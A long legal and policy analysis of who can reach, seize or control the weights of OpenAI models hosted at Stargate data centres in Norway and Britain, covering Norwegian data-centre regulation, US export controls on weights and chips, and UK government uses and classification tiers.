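An operator has to register with Nkom before it starts operating. It must give its name and address, the site's location, the services it offers, its subscribed power and expected starting date, and any Norwegian public bodies among its customers. Nscale sells the service at Narvik and Nordscale manages the building, so either or both could be the registered operator. An assessor should ask which is registered, because that company will receive most of the orders described here.

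The security duties are general but cover much of what matters for custody:

- The operator must assess risks, control and log access, and have procedures for deletion and backups. It must also check that its suppliers and contractors follow the rules.
- It must tell Nkom without undue delay about serious breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and tell customers how to protect themselves against specific, significant threats.
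- Nkom can order an independent security audit at the operator's expense and receive the results.
- Fines can reach 5% of the company's annual turnover.

These duties apply to the hosting service. They don't require the operator to find out which models a tenant runs, and the registration form has no question about it.

Norwegian authorities gained faster access to data centres' customer information on 1 July 2026. According to *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, data centre operators must now keep up-to-date records of their customers' names, contact details and the location of their physical equipment. Under certain conditions, they must disclose records on specified customers to Nkom, the National Security Authority, the security police, and ordinary police and prosecutors. They must also have a representative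 in Norway with the authority and knowledge to respond, and the register must now name the building's owner.

The Norwegian Government proposed the change because police who enter a data centre find rows of racks and cables and often can't tell whose they are. They might want to switch off one server that is attacking others, but cutting the electricity to a whole hall could stop an essential service. According to the paper, the power covers only customer details and the location of equipment. Police need another law for anything else, including a customer's files.

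Two other powers affect whether a model keeps running. For reasons of national security, Nkom or the ministry can require an operator to restrict use of its services. In a crisis, Nkom can also order operators to run and maintain their services with staff and technical systems in Norway. This second order would bind Nscale or Nordscale for the hall and its power supply, but it is not clear that it would bind Microsoft, whose servers might depend on a key service abroad.

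### A Norwegian order for a disk at Narvik

Suppose the Narvik site is open and Norwegian police suspect that an unknown person trained a model there on stolen medical records. They believe the weights would prove it. They know Nscale owns the site but don't know that Microsoft's keys are outside Norway, so they start with Nscale.

1. The police ask a court to order Nscale Norway AS to hand over the disks. Because the weights are probably a trade secret, the court has to decide that access is necessary. Nscale could object that Microsoft, as the tenant, is the real possessor. In that case the police could ask for permission to search the building and seize the disks themselves. Nscale's contract may require it to warn Microsoft, but no contract excuses it from a valid order.

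2. Nscale has to find the right disks. It knows which racks it rents to Microsoft but can't tell what is on them. Storage systems also commonly spread a large file over many disks. If a model of one terabyte were spread evenly over 100 disks, each would hold 10 GB, so a single disk would be of little use even without encryption.

3. A technician removes the disks and hands them over. If the court still has to rule on trade secrets, the police must seal the material in front of a representative of the company. At this point the order has succeeded on its own terms.

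4. The police try to read the disks and fail. With a 256-bit key, even a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need, on average:

$$\frac{2^{255}}{10^{18}\ \text{per second}} \approx 6 \times 10^{58}\ \text{s} \approx 2 \times 10^{51}\ \text{years}$$

During a search, Norwegian police can order anyone who deals with a computer system to provide the information needed to access it. Nscale has to comply, but it doesn't have the key, so it can't give the police access.

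The police would next turn to Microsoft, which has a Norwegian subsidiary. Following the Tidal ruling, they would ask what that subsidiary can do from Norway. If one of its engineers can have the key service decrypt the disks, a court would probably let the police use that access, even though the key is abroad. The Supreme Court also noted in the Tidal case that, in practice, production orders already apply to objects outside Norway. If the subsidiary only sells software and has no such access, the police would have a much weaker case, because Tidal was able to retrieve its own data.

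The police would then have to request legal assistance from the country where the key is. Norway and the United States have both joined the Convention on Cybercrime, which provides for such requests, but the other country's authorities would apply their own law and could take months.

The result changes with the key holder:

| Who can release the key | What the police get |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, with access only from abroad | encrypted disks, unless another country helps |
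| Microsoft, with access for staff in Norway | probably usable weights |
| OpenAI alone, in the United States | encrypted disks, but perhaps weights from a running server |
| Nscale, in a cluster it manages | usable weights from the first order |
| OpenAI and Microsoft together | encrypted disks, unless both cooperate |

The third row is the easiest to misjudge because, even if OpenAI holds the only master key, the police could order Microsoft's staff in Norway to copy the decrypted weights from a running server. Keeping the key abroad therefore protects the weights only on disks that leave the building, unless the servers use confidential computing or the order can't reach their administrators either.

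Microsoft's June tables listed GPT-4o as available with processing in UK South. A British order to the right Microsoft company could therefore already have reached usable weights of that older model, even without a Stargate site. No order to Nscale could have reached them at Loughton or Cobalt Park.

### How seriously to take the risk

One view is that legal access by an ally is too remote to influence where a company puts a model. Weights are rarely good evidence, because police can learn what a model told a suspect from the conversation and can test how the model behaves by sending it requests. Britain and Norway are also military allies of the United States, and seizing an American company's most valuable files would damage that relationship when they could get most of what they need by paying for access. Norway's government has intervened under the Security Act, its broadest power, in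 only a very limited number of cases, according to the law firm Thommessen's *The Norwegian government implements unprecedented FDI measures*.

Those who would plan for an order can point to the same cases, and to the fact that a data centre lasts for decades, much longer than any government. On 1 July 2024 the Norwegian government used section 2-5 to block the sale of Søre Fagerfjord, a private property in Svalbard, and banned negotiations over it. In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from new British users. Neither case involved model weights, but in both an allied government used broad powers in a way that the owner or company may not have expected.

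The first view is probably right that an order to hand over a frontier model is unlikely, but it leaves out more likely orders, such as to identify a tenant, restrict a service or keep it running in a crisis. Authorities could issue these without any interest in the weights, and some would go to an operator that may know nothing about the model. Planning for them also takes little extra effort, because most protections against a thief with a stolen disk work equally well against a seizure.

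The Norwegian Government's *The data centre industry* sets the aim that the most critical digital services should run from data centres in Norway or allied countries. A Norwegian bank or ministry that came to depend on a model at Narvik would want it to restart even if the links abroad failed. That requires a key in Norway and someone there who can release it. OpenAI or Microsoft would have to choose between allowing this and keeping the key abroad, which makes a Norwegian order harder to carry out. The customer and the model's owner should settle that choice before the weights arrive, and the contract should name the company whose staff can release the key and the country they work from.

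## How US export controls treat weights held in Britain and Norway

An American laboratory ordinarily needs no US export licence to run a closed model at Narvik or in Britain. The only standing rule on model weights was removed from the regulations on 19 November 2026, and the Commerce Department had never enforced it. But in June 2026 the department sent letters restricting two named models. The restrictions took effect the same day and applied in every country.

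### When a copy becomes an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them, and part 734 defines the acts they cover. An American item remains subject to the EAR after it leaves the country, so a file sent from California to Norway is still covered when someone forwards it from there.

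Four kinds of act matter for weights:

- An export is sending an item out of the United States by any means, including a network. Uploading readable weights to a server at Narvik is an export to Norway, even if the server's user is an American company.
- A reexport is sending the item from one foreign country to another, such as from Norway to Sweden.
- An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. Microsoft would make one if it gave a Norwegian company a copy at Narvik.
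- A release is letting a foreign person see technology or source code. In the United States this is a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Abroad it is a "deemed reexport" if the person comes from a third country. US permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign persons.

Not every export needs a licence. Whether one is needed depends on how the regulations classify the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. For example, a laboratory that shows weights to a French researcher in San Francisco makes a deemed export to France, but it needs a licence only if the regulations require one for exporting that item to France.

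Whether a release of weights fits the definition is less settled. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form of a program, and weights don't clearly belong to any of the three. The withdrawn rule classed them as technology. When Commerce ended its June restriction, its letter also lifted the licence requirement for any "deemed export or deemed reexport" of the models (quoted in Cyber Security News, 2026). The department evidently believes that giving a foreign employee access to a model can be an export.

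The bureau has long held that a theoretical ability to open a file does not count as a release. A foreign engineer with administrator access at Narvik therefore has not received the weights, in the legal sense, until she uses that access to get at them.

Customers who send requests to a model receive text but no weights, so under the ordinary definitions nobody exports the model to them. The bureau once reasoned the same way about rented computers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that selling computing capacity falls outside the EAR because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Commerce departed from this reasoning twice in 2026, in June for models and in November for chips.

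### What the encryption exclusion covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* sets out a list of exclusions. One of them covers sending, taking or storing encrypted technology or software, on four conditions:

1. The data is unclassified.
2. The encryption is end-to-end. The data stays encrypted from the sender, or the edge of the sender's own network in its country, to the intended recipient or the edge of the recipient's network. No third party gets the means to decrypt it.
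3. The encryption meets the US federal standard FIPS 140-2 or its successor, or is at least as effective.
4. Nobody intentionally stores the data in Russia or in a country in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

Britain and Norway satisfy the fourth condition. A laboratory that adapted a model for military purposes might have to use the State Department's similar exclusion for military items instead. Going by the wording in a JD Supra comparison, that exclusion is stricter because it also rules out intentionally sending the data to a person in a listed country.

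At Narvik, the second condition would need the most care. For example, OpenAI might send a model to servers it rented there from Microsoft. If OpenAI were the intended recipient and Microsoft held a spare key for restarting the servers, Microsoft would be a third party with the means of decryption, and the exclusion would not apply. If Microsoft received the model under its own licence, it would be the intended recipient and could hold the key.

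The exclusion covers only sending and storing encrypted weights, so it no longer applies once a server in Norway decrypts them to run the model. Anyone who provides a key or password, knowing that it will give someone readable technology, also needs the same authorisation as for sending that technology unencrypted. Keeping the master key in California therefore doesn't avoid an export once a server at Narvik can read the weights.

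Confidential computing makes the question harder because the weights are readable only inside protected hardware. The bureau is not known to have said whether making them readable there counts as a release to anyone. Until it does, a cautious laboratory would treat running the model as an export and check whether it needs a licence. Relying on the exclusion is safer for an encrypted backup in Norway that nobody decrypts there.

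### The rise and removal of classification 4E091

In its last week, the Biden administration created the first general export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. It added the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to the control list under a new classification, 4E091.

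A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each fragment of text, and $D$ is the number of fragments in its training data. A model that used a trillion parameters for every fragment would reach the threshold at:

$$D = \frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 10^{12}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13}$$

That is about 17 trillion fragments. A model of the same size that used only a tenth of its parameters at a time could train on ten times as much text before 4E091 applied.

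The rule did not control open weights, which anyone can download, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the rule also exempted closed models above the threshold if they were less powerful than the best open ones. Older closed models would therefore have become exempt as open ones improved.

The rule required a licence to export closed 4E091 weights to any country, including Britain and Norway, but an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization waived this for most American companies. Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could use it to export the weights anywhere except to arms-embargoed countries. Britain and Norway were among 18 favoured allies. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the bureau meant to allow storage abroad only under stringent security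 conditions. OpenAI or Microsoft could therefore have run a 4E091 model at Narvik without applying for a licence, if the site was secure enough.

If the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the favoured group, the bureau would have started from a presumption of denial when considering a licence, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A related provision extended the control to certain weights produced abroad with advanced American chips. A closed model trained entirely at Narvik could therefore have come under American law without ever having been in the United States.

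The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before publication, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that the under secretary in charge, Jeffery Kessler, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it.

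4E091 stayed in the regulations because a press release can't repeal it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the GAO in November 2025 to decide whether the announcement was a "rule" under the law that lets Congress review regulations. In February 2026 the bureau sent the White House a draft to rescind parts of the framework, but it withdrew the draft on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In a mid-year review, Miller & Chevalier (2026) still found no formal rescission.

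The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that it removed 4E091, along with the provision on weights produced abroad and the exception for allies, which had no purpose without the licence requirement. The rule is an "interim final" one, so it applies at once, but details may change because the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The text uses "SI" instead of "AI" because a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents.

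For 22 months, the regulations contained a control on weights that officials never enforced. An American company that sent a covered model to Britain or Norway in that time probably took little legal risk. It would have qualified for the exception if its storage was secure enough, and for most of the period the department had also said publicly that it would not enforce the rule.

### What controls remain on weights

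Without 4E091, the weights of a closed general-purpose model most likely fall under EAR99, the residual class for items that are subject to the regulations but not on the control list. Companies can send EAR99 items to Britain or Norway without a licence unless the recipient or the use is prohibited, for example because the recipient is on a US blacklist or the sender knows that the item is for a prohibited weapons programme. A model specially designed for hacking might come under an older entry for intrusion software. These exceptions do not ordinarily affect a commercial model at Narvik.

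The exception is a model that Commerce has singled out. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

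Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau tell one company that it needs a licence for a stated item without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports two legal bases: a power in a 2018 statute to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, part of the rules on military-intelligence uses.

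According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government acted after a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaws found with this method were minor and could also be found with other public models. The Commerce Department later let selected entities use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models.

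During those 18 days, using a European server would not have preserved a customer's access. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* cites a Reuters report that Amazon's cloud business had confirmed a request from Anthropic to revoke access in all regions. A contract that fixes processing in Norway doesn't stop the model's owner from switching it off on American orders. A customer that needs continuity should keep an older or different model ready. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so even an older one from the same company would have worked.

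Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI, without a legal order, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. Such a request creates no licence requirement. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default.

### Which rules apply to the GPUs

Nvidia can supply advanced GPUs to Britain and Norway without a licence in most cases. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the US already required a licence for shipments to about 40 countries, and to any company, wherever it operated, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list. Britain and Norway are not on it, and Nscale's parent is British. If a Chinese company bought Nscale, further shipments to Narvik would need a licence.

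The November rule also attaches a condition to tenants. Section 744.24 requires a licence for chips if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to or for companies from China, Macau or the other D:5 countries. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

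$$4{,}500 \times 8 = 36{,}000 \qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{36{,}000} \approx 333\ \text{GPUs}$$

ByteDance's subsidiary rented about seven times that many at Glomfjord. A data centre that already exceeded the limit when the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it risks restrictions on future exports. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank videos or products.

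Suppliers have to do much of the checking by asking data centres about their customers. If a data centre can't or won't answer, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nscale therefore has to tell Nvidia more about its tenants than it has told the public. The limit also applies across "linked" data centres that share work as one system. If Narvik shared work with a site that had a large Chinese tenant, new GPUs for Narvik could need a licence. Microsoft uses Narvik for its own cloud, so a link with Nscale's other tenants is unlikely.

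The chip rule can reach models indirectly because, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it also applies when someone uses remote computing to train or supply models for companies from the restricted countries. Microsoft's sales of a model to a Chinese firm's Oslo office might count towards the limit, even though Microsoft is not from a restricted country. It is unclear how anyone would measure one customer's share of machines that serve thousands of customers at once.

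The rule could change in court or in Congress. WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has any authority over remote computing, because the bureau had supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently thinking a new statute was necessary. If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass that bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. No pending bill is known to revive 4E091.

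### One copy from the United States to Narvik and beyond

Suppose OpenAI sends a closed model to Microsoft's servers at Narvik, and copies later go elsewhere. The last column shows what would happen if Commerce had sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic and the same requirement applied to Microsoft.

| Step | Legal category | Licence needed today | Licence needed under such a letter |
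|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stores an encrypted copy at Narvik and keeps the key | not an export | no | probably not |
| The servers get the key and decrypt the model | export to Norway | no | yes |
| A Swedish engineer at Narvik copies the weights from memory | deemed reexport to Sweden | no | yes |
| Microsoft sends a readable copy to its Swedish data centre | reexport to Sweden | no | yes |
| Microsoft gives a copy to a Norwegian company | in-country transfer | no | yes |
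| That company sends a copy to a firm in China | reexport to China | depends on the firm and the use | yes |

The table assumes that nobody in the first five rows is on a US blacklist or plans a prohibited use. The company that sends a copy onwards has to check this. OpenAI might never learn of later transfers, which is another reason for a contract clause on where copies may go. Norway's own export controls also apply to copies that leave Norway.

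Microsoft could have taken the fourth step under the AI Diffusion Rule as well, because the exception covered American companies. The last step would have needed a licence, which the bureau would have been expected to refuse. Today, supplying chips to a data centre that rents 400 B200s to an ordinary Chinese company requires a licence, but sending that company the weights of a finished frontier model may not. The section on remote computing does not cover such a transfer, because sending a file is not providing computing power. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons not to give its weights away, and Commerce could stop a planned transfer with a letter if it learned of it in time.

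### Whether the law should control weights

Supporters of export controls on model weights point out that chip rules mainly limit who can train a frontier model, while running a copied one takes far fewer chips. Since nobody can recall a copy, they argue, the government has to set its conditions before the first one leaves the country. A licence exception can also carry security requirements, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have given sites such as Narvik a legal minimum for security, which they now lack.

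Opponents reply that thieves will ignore licensing rules, and that the companies that follow them, such as OpenAI and Microsoft, already have strong reasons to guard their models. But a company bases its security spending on its own possible losses, and a stolen model could also harm people who never dealt with the company. That is a good argument for a legal minimum standard of security, at least for models that could do serious damage.

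The argument against controls became stronger in June. Dean Ball, a former White House official, pointed out that the directive could bar even foreigners living in the United States, and The Indian Express noted that users might have to prove their citizenship. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone could stop the release of new frontier models. A British ministry or Norwegian bank would also have reason to avoid any model that a foreign government can withdraw overnight.

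Most of that damage came from the June order's scope, which covered every foreign user, including those in allied countries. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled copies of the weights and did not stop customers in Oslo or London from sending requests to the models. The June episode is therefore better evidence against sudden orders sent by letter than against a published rule on weights.

A published rule needs a workable threshold, however, and the number of training operations is a crude one. Developers learn to get the same ability from less training, so a dangerous closed model could eventually be trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. The exemption tied to open models kept the rule from covering too much but did not address this problem. The bureau could instead base the threshold on tests of what a model can do, but that would risk disputes like the one in June, when the government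 and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a single jailbreak was.

For sites in allied countries, a narrow rule with clear security conditions would probably be less disruptive than having no rule until the bureau sends a letter. But no laboratory ever had to prove to the bureau that a site like Narvik met the AI Diffusion Rule's security conditions, so any estimate of the cost of complying is still a guess.

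## Government and national-security uses planned for OpenAI models in Britain

OpenAI presented Stargate UK partly as a way to run its models in Britain for public services and national security. British civil servants use OpenAI's models, mostly for office work, but neither OpenAI nor the government has announced a use that involves storing the model weights on government computers.

### What OpenAI and the government promised

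In September 2025 OpenAI gave four examples of work that might need local computing power: critical public services, regulated industries such as finance, research projects and "national security partnerships". It didn't name a ministry, a contract or a model for any of them.

The list followed an agreement from two months earlier, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), in which OpenAI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) named justice, defence and security, and education technology as areas where they might work together. They also agreed to look for ways to build the AI infrastructure ministers wanted, perhaps with OpenAI taking part in the AI growth zones. They mentioned training and evaluating new models in Britain as well as running finished ones, which was more than Stargate UK later offered.

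The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it leaves later procurement decisions open, so a ministry that wants OpenAI's models still has to buy them in the ordinary way. It introduces most of its specific ideas with the word "may", and its firmer promises are only to identify opportunities and improve understanding of risks. OpenAI (2025) called them "non-binding commitments to explore" and left defence and security out of its own summary.

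The memorandum does not mention model weights. In its closest passage, on technical information, the two sides agreed to work on understanding what models can do and what security risks they bring. This could include a new information-sharing programme with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The institute doesn't need custody of the weights for that, because it can test a model by sending requests to the developer's machines. The programme could cover how OpenAI protects its weights, but the memorandum doesn't specify this.

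### What departments use

The largest known agreement is with the Ministry of Justice. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) announced on 22 October that 2,500 of the ministry's employees would get ChatGPT Enterprise. Staff in an earlier pilot had used it for writing, compliance and legal work, research and document analysis.

On its web page *AI Assistants*, the Ministry of Justice reports more than 2,000 pilot users, but this figure combines users of ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot also uses OpenAI models, which Microsoft runs under its own licence, so the ministry probably uses OpenAI's weights through two companies with different terms.

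The UK government's *OpenAI to expand into UK Data hosting after major growth deal* also forecast that AI would save the ministry 240,000 working days a year. ChatGPT could account for only a small part of that. The pilots saved about half an hour per user per day, so with 220 working days a year of 7.4 hours each:

$$\frac{2{,}500 \times 0.5\ \text{h} \times 220}{7.4\ \text{h}} \approx 37{,}000\ \text{days}$$

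The rest would have to come from other tools, such as the ministry's in-house software for transcribing probation interviews.

A procurement notice may show the purchase itself. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's public contracts database, records that the ministry awarded a "Foundational AI Tool Licence" contract to the reseller CDW on 25 September. It is worth £6,753,400 and runs from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2027. The notice names neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT, though the timing fits. If the contract paid only for the 2,500 ChatGPT users, the price would be:

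$$\frac{£6{,}753{,}400}{2{,}500 \times 24\ \text{months}} \approx £113\ \text{per user per month}$$

That is several times the $30 a month Microsoft has listed for Copilot, so the contract probably covers more users or other products as well, if it includes ChatGPT at all. It gives no hosting terms. The location field reads "Any region", but this normally describes where the supplier will do the work and doesn't show where the data or the model is.

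The UK government wrote that businesses would be able to keep data on "secure, sovereign servers", but OpenAI promised only to store data in the UK, starting with the Ministry of Justice from 24 October. The model that processes the ministry's files may therefore run abroad. The ministry may have negotiated stronger terms, but it has not published the contract.

Other parts of government were using OpenAI's technology before any of these agreements. In July 2025 OpenAI listed among these uses a chatbot that gives small businesses advice from GOV.UK, the government's website, and tools within Humphrey, a set of AI assistants for civil servants. One of them, Consult, sorts the public's replies to government consultations. The chatbot uses OpenAI's API, but OpenAI did not say whether the Humphrey tools use its models directly or through Azure, or in which country the models run.

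A smaller DSIT contract shows how hard it can be to trace a model from procurement records. Find Tender's *API Access OpenRouter* (2025) records a one-year agreement from 1 November 2025, worth £104,000 before VAT. OpenRouter gives customers one connection to models from many developers and passes each request to a company that hosts the chosen model. The notice describes the purchase only as access to AI models through "an integrated platform", which leaves unclear whether DSIT used OpenAI's models. An assessor would need OpenRouter's settings and logs to find out where the weights were.

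DSIT also confirmed that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI", as UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported in March. DSIT was replying to a freedom-of-information request from Valliance, a consultancy that describes itself as "AI-native".

In April OpenAI nevertheless told ITPro that it was "delivering on the commitments" in the memorandum to bring frontier AI into public services. Both statements can be true, because DSIT answered only for its own trials and OpenAI can point to the Ministry of Justice. But the commitments are so loose that almost any sale to a department would count as delivery. DSIT's reply is also good evidence that, by March, it had not arranged a trial that would have needed a local copy of the weights.

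### What each classification tier demands

Britain sorts government information into three tiers according to the damage a leak could do and the attackers the information must be protected from. The policy describes the required protection in general terms, and each department's security staff decide whether a particular system provides it.

| Tier | Possible damage from a leak | Hosting |
|---|---|---|
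| OFFICIAL | moderate at most | commercial cloud, after a risk assessment |
| SECRET | a threat to life, or serious damage to security or foreign relations | secure network on dedicated, protected hardware |
| TOP SECRET | widespread loss of life, or a threat to the country's security or economy | separate network on dedicated hardware with the strongest protection |

The OFFICIAL classification covers most government work. Some sensitive material, such as a probation file, carries the extra marking OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, which restricts who may read it but doesn't move it to a higher tier. A department can put OFFICIAL material in an ordinary cloud region if it is satisfied with the supplier's security and contract. No general rule requires the data to stay in Britain, but a department can insist on it. The uses that OpenAI and the Ministry of Justice have described look like OFFICIAL work,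 but neither has published the classification.

An ordinary cloud region isn't suitable for SECRET data, even if it is in Newcastle instead of Virginia. Customers share its hardware, people can reach its management systems from the internet, and many of the engineers with administrator access have no British security clearance. It may also depend on login or update services in another country.

A model for SECRET work has to run inside the protected network, with its weights stored there, because the requests themselves may be secret. If an analyst asks a model to summarise an intelligence report, the request includes the report, and sending it to OpenAI's ordinary servers would be a leak.

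That changes several of the controls a model's owner would normally rely on:

- The owner can deliver the encrypted weights on a disk or over a one-way link, but the servers inside can't contact a key service in California. The key has to be inside too, so the owner can't revoke it remotely.
- The owner can't watch from outside for administrators copying the weights, since activity logs stay in the network.
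- Each new version has to arrive in the same controlled way, so a secret system may run an older model than the public does.
- If officials train the model further on secret documents, it may memorise parts of them. The altered weights would then be secret as well, and the owner couldn't take them back to its own office.

Custody of the weights depends on who runs the protected system. If the ministry's staff administer the machines, the government has practical custody, even if its contract forbids copying. A cloud company can instead run an isolated system with its own vetted staff, as Google is to do for the Ministry of Defence. The company's administrators, rather than the government's, could then copy the weights.

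In 2024 Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, and in January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI has since set narrower conditions for the US military. *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a "cloud-only" deployment in which OpenAI keeps its safety software running and its security-cleared staff stay involved. Those conditions leave OpenAI some control over a model that does classified work. It would probably want similar conditions in Britain, where it would need staff with British clearance.

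No closed OpenAI model is publicly known to run on SECRET or TOP SECRET systems in Britain. This is only weak evidence that none does, because governments seldom announce such systems. Microsoft could also supply an OpenAI model to a British agency under its own licence, without the agency signing a contract with OpenAI.

OpenAI's open-weight models are a separate case. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, which anyone may download and run. The model has about 117 billion parameters, most of them stored at roughly half a byte each:

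$$117 \times 10^9 \times 0.5\ \text{bytes} \approx 59\ \text{GB}$$

The open-weight model fits on one data-centre GPU, and a British agency could copy it onto a TOP SECRET network without telling OpenAI. There is some demand for such systems. Kurrant's *Britain bets big on AI transformation* describes a government fellowship whose engineers are meant to build AI for classified documents on networks with no outside connection. Anyone assessing whether "an OpenAI model" runs at a secret site should therefore specify a closed model.

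### What the pause changed

Officials treated the first phase of Stargate UK as more certain than OpenAI did. In October 2025 the UK government wrote that phase one "will see up to 8,000 NVIDIA GPUs" deployed in early 2026. After the pause in April 2026, uses already under way could continue.

| Use | Did it depend on Stargate UK? | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT at the Ministry of Justice | no | none known |
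| Humphrey, Consult and the GOV.UK chatbot | no, they came first | none known |
| Storing customers' data in Britain | no, OpenAI called it separate | none |
| Running OpenAI's newest models in Britain for public services and banks | yes, if bought directly from OpenAI | no start date |
| National security partnerships | partly | none announced, and one possible site fewer |

If the CDW contract paid for ChatGPT, its timing supports the first row. Bidding closed on 8 September 2025, eight days before OpenAI announced Stargate UK.

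The fourth row shows the main loss. A hospital or bank that needs an OpenAI model to run in Britain can still use Azure's UK South region, though perhaps only for older models. Stargate UK might have offered newer ones under OpenAI's own terms.

The pause's effect on national security is less clear, because OpenAI never explained how the partnerships would work. A rented hall at Cobalt Park, shared with other customers' machines, would have needed a separate protected area, vetted staff and its own network before it could handle SECRET material, so the pause didn't remove a secret facility. If the government wanted a closed OpenAI model for secret work, it could still ask for a copy on a system it already has, and a single rack might be enough.

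Other British capacity has grown in the meantime. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports that BT and Nscale are building data centres at three existing BT sites, and that the London company Doubleword already runs models on the university's Isambard-AI supercomputer. Neither project is known to involve OpenAI's closed models.

### Whether an American model in Britain is sovereign

Ministers have used "sovereign" to mean several things. In the memorandum, the UK government and OpenAI defined sovereign AI as Britain continuing to drive research and taking part in developing the technology. Three months after the memorandum, the word described servers that store data. In September, OpenAI used it for American models running on GPUs in Britain.

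The government's case for local capacity is partly economic. Data centres bring investment, and companies that worry about where their data goes may adopt AI sooner if that data stays in the country. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, also argued that the partnership would give Britain "agency" over how AI develops, according to OpenAI. The government claimed that storing data in Britain strengthens privacy, accountability and resilience against cyber threats.

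The claim about accountability is the easiest to defend, since British regulators and courts can reach a machine in Britain more easily than one in Texas. A local model with local keys could also keep working if an undersea cable were cut. The claim about cyber threats is weaker because hackers can break into a badly protected server wherever it is.

Critics' first concern is who can switch the service off. Salmon (2025), in *OpenAI partnership sparks debate on UK digital & AI sovereignty*, reported renewed scrutiny of this question within days of the Ministry of Justice deal. Earlier that month, the Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, had argued that American export controls, sanctions and cloud terms all let suppliers end access in line with US foreign policy. It warned that the US government could cut off European governments by executive action and leave them "no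 recourse".

Events have since supported much of that argument. The US Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic would have cut off overnight any British ministry that relied on Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and a data centre on Tyneside would not have prevented this.

The critics' argument applies less well to a model copy on a government network, because an American company can't switch it off from outside. The table compares the arrangements by what Britain could do in a dispute.

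| | ChatGPT with UK storage | Stargate UK as planned | Closed model on a government network | Open-weight model on British machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in Britain | not promised | yes | yes | yes |
| Developer can switch it off | yes | yes | probably not | no |
| Developer can withhold new versions | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Officials can copy the weights | no | no | if they administer the machines | yes |

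Stargate UK would have been sovereign only in its location. That has some legal and practical value, but to keep a service running through a dispute with the US government, a minister would need a usable copy of the weights, the keys, and staff who can run the model without its developer.

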